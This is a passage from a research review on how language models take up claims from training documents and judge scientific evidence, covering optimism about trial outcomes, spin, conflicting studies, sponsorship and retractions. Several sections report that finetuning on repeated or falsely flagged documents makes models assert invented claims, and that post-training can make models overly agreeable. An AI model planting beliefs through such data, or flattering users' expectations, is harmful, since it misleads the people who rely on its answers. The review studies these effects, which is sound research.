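This doesn't show that models ignore sources when sources disagree. Slocum and colleagues changed the credibility of all the documents for a claim at once, so they didn't test conflicts between sources, such as a respected medical review contradicted by a blog. Other researchers have found signs that models can learn during training to give more weight to documents marked as reliable, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models favor more credible sources when claims in the prompt conflict.

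Models generally absorbed a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set many times worked about as well as the same amount of training on new documents. A model can therefore absorb a claim from repeated copies that contain no new evidence. Varying the documents made little difference to answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how far a claim spread into answers on related subjects. This suggests that a trial described in many different ways could have a wider influence than one copied word for word.

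Finetuning exaggerates these effects compared with ordinary pretraining. Half the documents in Slocum's experiments promoted a single claim, and none argued against it. In pretraining, documents promoting a real claim make up a tiny fraction of the text, and others may dispute it.

Training a model on documents that warn that a claim is false can still lead it to treat the claim as true. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) finetuned a much larger model on documents that described invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that the story was false. The model's answers treated the invented claims as true 2.5% of the time on average before this training and 88.6% afterwards, compared with 92.4% after training on the same kind of documents without warnings. *Negation Neglect* also reports that models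 recognised the claims as false when they had the same documents in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that labelling their documents as false made little difference, except for the least plausible claims.

Many articles about a discredited finding describe it at length before rejecting it. Such an article would be among the opposing documents in a count of support and opposition, but training on it might make a model more likely to assert the finding. The wording may matter. A reader commenting on *Negation Neglect* points out that models reportedly learn something very different from "X is not Y" than from a warning that "X is Y" is false. If so, an article saying that a supplement does not improve sleep would be a better correction than one that quotes the manufacturer's claim and calls it false.

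Who rejects the claim may matter as well. *gabeorosan's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes informal finetuning experiments in which models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false. They adopted the claim significantly less when a credible expert denied it in a statement of about the same length.

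## Whether models expect experiments to succeed too often

Someone planning a new trial of the sleep supplement might ask a language model how likely the trial is to find a benefit. A model that relies on the twelve favourable papers will give a high probability, even if most earlier trials found no benefit and were never published. Lee argues for the inherited-optimism hypothesis, which holds that models trained on a literature full of successes generally overestimate how often experiments succeed.

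It is plausible that language models overestimate how often experiments succeed, but not certain, because training text also contains information about failure. Lee cites an estimate that more than 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never win approval. A model trained on many such figures could predict that a new drug will fail and still repeat inflated claims about the drugs that succeeded.

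Lee proposes a direct test but has not run it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and show several models only what was known when each trial began, such as the drug, the disease and the design. The models would estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects them to give systematically higher probabilities to trials that failed.

A better measure of optimism is the average stated probability minus the actual success rate, across all the trials. Looking only at the failed trials could mislead, because if half of all trials succeed and a forecaster can't tell which, 50% is the right forecast for every trial but looks too high for those that failed. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 200 trials and about 4 for 500. Lee's sample would therefore be large enough to reveal a serious bias.

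### A gap in the literature and an error in a model

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposes a measure of the distortion in the literature. The null result gap is:

share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate

Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. A large project replicated 36% of 100 studies, so Chauhan estimates the gap at 56 percentage points. Chauhan's estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points, and Chauhan intends all three only as orders of magnitude. They probably overstate how much of the literature is false, because small replications often miss real effects.

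Despite its name, the null result gap leaves out unpublished experiments, since both shares are calculated from published hypotheses. Suppose a field runs 100 experiments, 10 of them work, and journals publish only those 10. If all 10 findings are true, the gap is zero. But a model that learned from these journals that experiments always work would overestimate the next experiment's chance of success by 90 percentage points.

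Chauhan stresses that the gap is a property of the publication system, not of language models. A model trained on psychology journals might predict that 92% of new experiments will succeed, or it might have learned enough about failed replications to predict far fewer. The only way to find out is to examine the model's own forecasts.

Chauhan also suggests that AI systems for research could amplify the bias by a factor of 2.18. This figure is the product of three multipliers: 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for writing hypotheses and 1.2 for grading them automatically. Chauhan chose these values with related studies in mind and did not measure them in a working system. Each multiplier is defined to be at least 1, so the calculation could not have shown a reduction in bias.

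### Hypotheses that predict no effect

The largest relevant study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examines which hypotheses models propose. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a model to extract each paper's background, central question and hypotheses, and discarded background that gave the hypotheses away. Then they gave 26 models the background and question, and asked each model to propose as many hypotheses as the paper had.

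Bao and colleagues counted substantive null hypotheses, in which the researcher actually predicts no effect, but not the formal "no difference" hypotheses that researchers set up only for a statistical test to reject. In one of their examples, researchers predicted that changing the mix of political views in people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing views would make people warmer towards that party, and o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan they were.

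Human authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8% of papers. Every model did so less often, and nearly all did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. At least one model did in the other 9.4%, compared with about 2% of all papers (a figure derived from other rates that Bao and colleagues report), so the models were somewhat sensitive to the question. Models given the paper's whole introduction still proposed nulls less often than human authors, and agents that could search the web also rarely proposed one.

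The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated some of the models' hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue the idea, with 5,259 scientists providing 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The probability rating affected willingness more than twice as strongly as the novelty rating. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas even when they rated them just as highly, perhaps because everyone knew the ideas came from AI. If scientists choose the ideas that sound most probable from a list with almost no nulls, their choices are unlikely to make up for the shortage.

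Bao and colleagues also had three models rate hypotheses on the same nine-point scales. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle, while the experts rated weak ideas harshly, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings never exceeded 0.35. One of the scales was the probability of being true, so this is the closest the study comes to measuring optimism. But it compares the models with expert opinion, and the experts could be too harsh.

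Across 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising, but it fell sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. AI editing alone is an unlikely cause, because the share of null statements did not change when Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

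A model can propose few null hypotheses without being optimistic about results. It might propose that a supplement improves sleep because the idea is worth testing, and still give it a 20% chance of being true. Bao and colleagues did not compare any of the models' hypotheses with experimental results.

### The file drawer or agreeable training

Bao and colleagues suggest that models propose few null results partly because scientists seldom publish them, so they seldom appear in training data. They also consider post-training as a possible cause. In post-training, developers adjust a model towards answers that people like, which can make the model too agreeable.

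The file drawer alone can't easily explain why models propose fewer nulls than human authors do. The human rate of 0.8% comes from papers that people wrote and posted, so it already reflects any reluctance to write about nulls. A model that matched the frequencies in such papers would have proposed nulls about as often as their authors did. In a separate sample of 2026 journal articles, the human rate was about 1.0% and no model exceeded 0.35%. News stories and web pages may contain even fewer nulls than journals, which could account for part of the difference.

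Another possible cause is sampling that favours likely answers, because it almost eliminates rare ones. If a null has a 1% probability and a positive hypothesis has 99%, squaring and rescaling these probabilities reduces the null's to about 0.01%. So if publication bias makes nulls rare in the training text, this sampling could make them even rarer in the output.

To test the role of post-training, Bao and colleagues compared three small pretrained models with versions further trained to follow instructions. The further-trained version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer nulls than the pretrained version, and that of Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer, but that of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. Post-training can remove most of a model's nulls, but it doesn't always do so. Three small models are too few to show which result is typical, or whether larger models behave the same way.

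The instructions may also have contributed. Bao and colleagues asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible". Null results are hard to publish, so a model following the instructions could have avoided them. Repeating the experiment without the word "publishable" would be an easy way to check.

### Forecasts of biological experiments

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) compares models' forecasts with real results. Each item in its benchmark, EDB-Bio, states a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that a hidden result supports the hypothesis. The benchmark also covers the genes that cancer cells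 need to grow and the genetic variants associated with human traits.

The ranking score in the table is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen supported hypothesis than to a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5. Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 models, starting from Qwen3.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
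| Qwen3-30B-A3B, without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability in text | 0.193 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with a single numerical output | 0.177 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their Brier scores were worse than those of a forecaster who always answered 50%. They also underestimated how often the experiments would support the hypotheses, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. Inherited optimism would have produced the opposite error.

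This does not show that the models are too pessimistic about real experiments, because the benchmark was built with equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses. In the original data on drugs and on cancer cell growth, only about 9% or 10% of measurements are hits. A forecaster who knew only the 9% rate would answer 9% every time, which would give a good Brier score of 0.08 on a natural sample but a poor 0.42 on the balanced one. The models' low probabilities might therefore accurately reflect how rarely such experiments produce hits. That is probably not the whole explanation, since telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly.

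The three sources of data also differ in how much publication bias they contain. The first two come from large screens that recorded both hits and misses, while the catalogue of genetic variants consists almost entirely of published hits. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 were best calibrated on the genetic variants. We would expect this if they had learned that reported associations are usually positive and so gave higher probabilities there, but the untrained Qwen3 showed no such pattern. Because Igoe and colleagues set the success rate to 50% in all three areas, the benchmark can't show whether a model expects more successes than there are in reality.

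### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues improved the forecasts by training Qwen3 on the results of experiments. For a stated probability p and an outcome θ of 1 or 0, one version received a reward of:

1 − (p − θ)²

This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means a model does best by stating the true probability. If a hypothesis has probability q of being supported and the model states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is smallest when p = q. The model therefore earns more reward by matching what experiments find, whereas in pretraining it lowers its loss by matching what people write.

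The training lowered Qwen3's Brier score from 0.334 to 0.193, and a version that outputs a single number instead of text reached 0.177. Some test results had appeared as evidence in the training items, including more than half of those on genetic variants, but removing them barely changed the scores.

When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of the areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. They acknowledge that calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses were supported in every area. A model that had learned to expect 50% would be far too optimistic in a field where 9% of experiments succeed. To correct inherited optimism this way, developers would need to train on successes and failures in the proportions that naturally occur.

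Every model in the benchmark also overreacted to new results to some extent. On the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the untrained Qwen3 changed its forecasts about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. Training brought one version close to the right amount. A model that overreacts could be especially easy to mislead with a one-sided set of papers, because each favourable result would move its forecast too far.

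Adding failures to ordinary training text might help as well. Lee describes work by Toniato and colleagues (2025), who included failed chemical reactions in a model's training data and found that it predicted reactions more accurately. The improvement shows that failures contain information a model can use, though not that the model had been too optimistic before.

### Remembering a trial instead of forecasting it

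A model tested on past trials may already have seen their results. To measure how serious this problem is, Fezzi (2026, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*) asked four models whether each of 675 late-stage cancer trials had been completed or stopped early. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best ranking score, at 0.92, and the other three scored between 0.77 and 0.87.

Some of that success came from a flaw in the data. The registry replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the number who actually enrolled, which is lower if the trial stopped early. Removing this field lowered the models' scores by 0.02 to 0.05.

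The effect of memory was harder to remove. When Fezzi showed the models a trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, they returned the exact eight-digit registry number, which can't be guessed from a design, for 43% to 69% of the trials. Given only the number and the title, every model ranked the trials about as well as it did with the full design. A good score on trials that a model has already encountered is therefore little evidence that it can judge new ones.

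Fezzi also tested the models on 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. The ranking scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.72. Having fewer remembered outcomes to draw on may not explain the whole drop, because these trials also differed in kind. Memory also doesn't seem to explain why some models did better than others. Claude's training data ended later than GPT-5.5's, but its lead was smallest on the trials that only Claude could have encountered and largest on those that neither could have. The last comparison rests on only nine stopped trials.

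As in EDB-Bio, the models did not overestimate success. Their average forecasts of completion for the 675 trials ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials were completed. Their recall errors were also pessimistic. Between 30% and 53% of the trials that a model recalled as having stopped early had been completed.

But a trial can run to completion and find no benefit, and it can stop for reasons unrelated to whether the drug works. Efficacy or futility was the reported reason for only 16% of the stopped trials, while many more had trouble recruiting patients or lost their funding. Publication bias depends on what a trial found, so a model could have learned a strong bias toward positive results and still underestimate how many trials finish.

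### Predicting replications

Replications offer another test that largely avoids publication bias. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used models to simulate the participants in 14 psychology and behavioural studies. In real replications, nine of these had succeeded and five had failed. A model answered each study's questionnaire 1,000 times, and the researchers checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect.

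The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted replications that succeeded with the share of replicable studies that the model identified. The best result in the abstract, from Mistral 7B, was 77%, but predicting that all 14 studies would replicate gives 78%. On the 11 studies it could complete, Mistral did slightly better than predicting success every time, with about 8 correct answers instead of 7, but one extra correct answer is very weak evidence of skill.

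The simulated participants erred mostly by failing to show effects that real people do show. This isn't evidence against inherited optimism, because the models were answering questionnaires, not estimating whether a study would replicate. At low temperatures, a setting that makes a model's answers less varied, the answers were so similar that effects reached as much as 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in the real replication project exceeded 2. The models may also have memorised the replication results, which the organisers published in 2018, well before developers trained these models.

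### An experiment that would isolate inherited optimism

A convincing test on real studies would combine Lee's question with safeguards against the problems that Fezzi and EDB-Bio reveal. Researchers would collect forecasts for unfinished studies, using the details investigators registered at the start. They would ask whether each study will find a significant effect on its main outcome, and keep successes and failures at their natural rate. They would also need every result, including those that never reach a journal, because a sample of published outcomes would hide the bias they were looking for.

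Researchers testing for this bias must ask models about experiments rather than published articles. A model that expects 96% of ordinary psychology articles to support their first hypothesis is right about the articles. It has inherited optimism from the published literature only if it expects a similar success rate from experiments that will be published whatever their results. Registered reports that are accepted but unfinished would therefore make good test cases, especially if the model had to forecast their results without knowing they were registered reports.

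If a model overestimates how often experiments succeed, the cause could be optimism inherited from published research or a tendency to agree with whatever the question suggests. Asking about failure as well as success would help separate the two. Inherited optimism should raise the stated chance that a trial succeeds and lower the stated chance that it fails. An agreeable model might raise both, for example by giving 60% to success in one conversation and 60% to failure in another.

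Lee suggests comparing medical fields to see whether models make larger errors where publication bias is stronger. This would be informative, but fields also differ in how much people write about them and how predictable their experiments are. To show that publication bias causes the larger errors, researchers would need to control the training text, as Krestnikov did with correct and incorrect mathematics.

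Researchers could invent several thousand drugs and simulate a trial of each, with 40% of the trials finding a benefit. One model would train on reports of all the trials. A second would train on a literature that includes every positive result but only a tenth of the null ones, so about 87% of its reports would be positive. Both models would receive the same number of reports, and neither would have any other information about the drugs.

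The researchers would then ask both models about new trials from the same simulation. If the first model predicted success about 40% of the time and the second about 87%, the second would have inherited the full bias. If the second model's figure fell between the two, it would have partly corrected for the missing results. Repeating the test after training both models to be agreeable would show whether that training adds to the bias. Another version could include articles explaining that journals reject most null results, to test whether a model can use that information to lower its forecasts.

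## How models judge flawed, sponsored and retracted studies

A model could make up for a biased literature by reading each paper critically. Suppose a user gives a model one of the twelve supplement papers and asks whether the supplement works. The trial was small and found no significant benefit on its main outcome, but the abstract recommends the supplement. The manufacturer paid for the trial, and the journal has since retracted the paper. A careful reader would trust the paper less for each of these reasons. Researchers have tested how models respond to most of these warning signs, though usually one at a time.

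### Spin in the abstract

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models the abstracts of 30 cancer trials. None of the trials had found a significant effect on its main outcome, but every abstract overstated the treatment's benefit. For an earlier study of human readers, researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin, at nearly the same length, and replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A". One original concluded that the treatment was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the rewrite said it was "not more effective".

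The models Yun and colleagues tested included versions of Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral and OLMo 2, along with seven models specialised in medicine. When asked whether each abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, but a few models gave the same answer for every abstract.

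The models then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Cancer researchers and clinicians in the earlier study had rated treatments 0.71 points higher on average when they read the version with spin. The models' average gap was 3.38 points, and all 22 had a larger gap than the experts, including those best at detecting spin. A model can therefore recognise spin when asked about it and still be misled by it when rating the treatment.

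The gap doesn't show how much of the error comes from believing the spin. The models may also have responded more strongly than the experts to a plain statement in the rewritten abstract that the treatment failed, which would be correct. The two versions can also contain different numbers. In one pair, the original abstract emphasised a significant result in a subgroup of women, and the rewritten one gave the nonsignificant result for all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the treatment 7 based on the original and 3 based on the rewritten version.

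Asking a model to check for spin before rating the treatment reduced the average gap to 1.14 points. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin worked less well, leaving a gap of 1.94. Asking the model to check was less effective on a second set of 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, where GPT-4o had written the versions without spin and the models detected spin only 60% of the time. On that set, giving models their own earlier answers about spin did not reduce the gap, probably because so many of those answers were wrong.

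Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models judging these summaries rated the treatment 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. No human readers judged the summaries, and it is unclear whether rewriting made the spin stronger.

### From one trial to a general claim

A model can also exaggerate an abstract that contains no spin. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One of these texts reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a trial of young people. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

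Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. The table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained such a conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts themselves. The last column gives the share when the prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

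| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries less faithful for every model tested with and without that request, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee have not tested an explanation for this. Setting the temperature to zero helped, cutting the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

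Experts who summarised 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not generalise significantly more than the articles themselves. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for those experts.

Some of these changes are harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a generalisation, and they didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The models they tested also date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently. But a change from "slept longer in this eight-week trial" to "improves sleep" removes the details a reader needs to judge the evidence. If people publish such summaries online, later models could learn the general claim without the trial's limits.

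### Weak designs and conflicting results

A model judging a study's design has to notice problems that the researchers may not mention. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested this on 24 papers about whether a virus related to a mouse tumour virus causes breast cancer in people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano answered a long questionnaire about each paper, and three experts per paper answered many of the same questions. Overall, the two GPT models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

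The Gemini models were more lenient. One paper only compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer, which can't show that a virus causes the disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that the paper met eight of ten criteria for establishing that a microbe causes cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that it met all ten.

All four models also did badly at finding contradictions within a paper. A human reader had found 13. Given the full papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each found one of the 13, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The researchers attribute this to the length of the papers, but a short passage also makes the problem easier to locate. The models also found several contradictions that the human reader had missed, and reported some that did not exist.

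*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a benchmark that tests whether models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviewers from the same studies. It has 284 questions from 100 reviews, such as whether a treatment makes strokes more or less common. The model can answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-4.1, o1, and Llama 3 and 4, and the medical models HuatuoGPT-o1 and OpenBioLLM.

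The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. Medical finetuning did not help. The models seldom answered that an effect was uncertain, and they did worst when the reviewers had judged it uncertain. They were also less accurate when the reviewers had less confidence in the evidence.

All 24 models gave the wrong answer to a question about methylphenidate (Ritalin) as a treatment for fatigue. In the only trial supplied, fatigue fell significantly among patients on the drug but not among those on the placebo. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue, while the reviewers had found no difference. A significant drop in one group and a nonsignificant drop in the other do not show that the groups differ, because the two drops could be nearly the same size. An abstract that reports results this way can easily mislead.

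Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer and only 41% of the time when none did. But they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide whether each study agreed. When a question had only one study, "agreement" meant little more than DeepSeek V3 having already answered correctly from that study. Other models showed the same trend. That is better evidence, though models often make the same mistakes.

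Missing information could also explain some of the errors. The models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles and saw just the abstracts of the rest, which seldom describe a trial's weaknesses. But missing information can't explain all the errors. For a trial of daily Covid testing in schools, the reviewers called the effect uncertain partly because many test results were missing. The full text was freely available, but DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and did not mention the missing data. Prompts that told models to grade each study's design did not solve the problem and lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points.

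Newer models have a different weakness when studies contradict each other. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. In 780 cases, the abstracts disagreed and nothing in them explained why. Human reviewers had chosen the better-supported conclusion, for example by preferring a randomised trial to preliminary research. The table shows how often each model agreed with the reference answer after being told what kind of evidence it had and how to handle it.

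| Model | Abstracts compatible | Unexplained conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | 10% |
| MedGemma-27B | 86% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85% | 12% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 34% |

In 69% of the failures on conflicts, the model did not commit to a main conclusion, while misreading the abstracts accounted for about 1%. Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra committed more often, but many of their answers followed a different study from the one the reviewers preferred. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning turned off and Gemini at its minimal setting, so both might do better with more reasoning.

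Some of this hedging may have been justified. In one case, rat studies disagreed about whether a heart hormone stimulates or inhibits renin, which helps regulate blood pressure. The reference answer is that it inhibits renin, but a careful reader of four abstracts might reasonably decline to choose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other conclusions can have some support.

Models were too definite in MedEvidence and too hesitant here. Both results would make sense if models mostly repeat papers' conclusions and do little to assess their methods. Such a model would repeat the conclusion of a single weak trial, but would list both sides when a strong trial contradicted a weak one. Neither benchmark tests this explanation directly. A better test would change one feature of a study, such as whether it assigned patients at random, and keep its results the same.

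### Who paid for the study

The sponsorship effect is a reason to trust a company's favourable study of its own product somewhat less, even if readers can find no flaw in it. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and the US public for *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* and found that a conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper's findings by 28% on average.

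No published experiment appears to have given models otherwise identical studies and changed only the stated sponsor, so it is unknown whether models apply a similar discount. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, from the University of Zurich, reports that models rated identical texts differently depending on the stated author, and were strongly biased against texts labelled as Chinese. Labels can therefore affect models' judgments, but this finding doesn't show that models respond to them sensibly.

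The 2026 appraisal study asked its four models to look for conflicts of interest, and some of the answers were poor. GPT-5 Nano suggested that university funding could be a conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged a possible commercial interest in laboratories with contracts from the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency. Models also often cited a paper's own declaration of no conflicts as their reason for finding none. The study gives examples of these mistakes but not rates, so it doesn't show how common they are.

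Authors often leave out their ties to companies, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues found, so relying on declarations is a serious weakness. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* describes InfluenceMapper, software that collects the ties authors do disclose. It extracted funders and other disclosed ties from 2,046 studies of benzene, cobalt and aspartame, and a person then decided which organisations belonged to or received money from industry. The software does not determine how much less to trust a sponsored study, and it can't find undisclosed ties.

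A test of sponsorship could use a measure from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how models combine conflicting estimates in a simulated group conversation and varies, among other things, whether a speaker discloses a conflict of interest. If one source gives the estimate a, the others average c, and the model answers y, the model's reliance on that source is:

(y − c) / (a − c)

Suppose one trial finds that the supplement improves sleep by 0.5 standard deviations, while other trials average 0.1. A model that answers 0.3 has a reliance of 0.5 on the first trial, because its answer is halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. If the model answers 0.34 when the trial's listed funder is a university instead of the manufacturer, its reliance is 0.6. Listing the manufacturer as the funder therefore lowered the model's reliance by 0.1.

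The test should also include results that hurt the sponsor. A manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate a finding that its own supplement failed, so a model should not discount that finding. A model that had merely learned to discount all company-funded results would discount it too.

### Retracted papers

Retraction should be the easiest warning sign to use, because the journal has already judged the paper. A retracted trial of a supplement should usually count as no evidence, rather than as evidence that the supplement doesn't work. But a model that learned the trial's findings may never have learned that it was retracted.

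Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models on 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The models received only each article's title and abstract and could not search the web. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. All three models failed to identify the retraction for 125 articles. When a model did identify a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong.

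Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and the models rarely reported them as retracted. They did so in 28 of about 48,800 usable answers based on titles and abstracts. They made 55 false reports when they had the full text, although about half of the full-text answers were unusable. Some false reports included detailed but invented retraction notices.

Across the three models, 15% of answers about retracted articles reported a retraction, compared with 0.06% of answers about the others. A reported retraction is therefore about 260 times as likely if the article was retracted. The same likelihood ratio for a denial is about 0.85, so a denial is almost no evidence that the article still stands.

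Even so, a model could easily be wrong when it reports a retraction, because retractions are rare. If one article in 1,000 had been retracted, only about 21% of the articles that a model reported as retracted would actually be retracted. The share could be even lower, since models probably identify obscure retractions less reliably than the famous ones that Thelwall chose. A model's report is a good reason to look for the retraction notice, but not to discard the paper.

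The models could not make up for this by judging the papers themselves. When Thelwall asked them whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 reported errors in 97% to nearly 100% of the articles in each journal, too many for its warnings to help readers decide which papers to trust less. The other models reported errors in more than half.

Searching online can solve the problem only if the search finds the retraction notice and the model uses it. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. When given the full texts, the three models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. This small sample suggests that models can use a retraction notice when it is in the text they are given.

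AI tools with access to online sources still miss many retractions. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted articles, ten of them among the most cited ever, and asked five questions about each: two for an overview of the topic and relevant articles, one for a summary of the paper, and two directly about the retraction.

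| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct | Articles listed without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last column counts articles that appeared in an overview or list with no mention of the retraction. Consensus, ScienceOS and SciSpace are designed for research, but none handled any article correctly throughout. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools' databases may not keep up with new retractions. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction counted as wrong.

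Neither study ran the same model with and without web access, so the benefit of searching remains unmeasured. Developers could use software to look up every retrieved paper in a retraction database and add a warning before the model reads it. This would at least cover the papers in the prompt, without relying on the model to check them.

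## How models weigh repeated claims against reliable sources

A model that searches for the sleep supplement will usually receive several documents, which may disagree. Suppose a government health agency reports that the supplement doesn't work, while two social media users say it does. A good answer depends on how reliable each source is and on whether the two users have independent evidence. Researchers have tested how models handle both questions, mostly with invented or simplified conflicts.

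### Repeated text and real majorities

*Whose Facts Win?* tests 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers showed each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and asked which value was right. They invented the people, places and sources so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. They measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer.

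All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Eleven favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

The researchers then tested a government table against three forms of social media support. The table below shows how much each form changed the models' preference on average, compared with one user against the government.

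| Support for the social media answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

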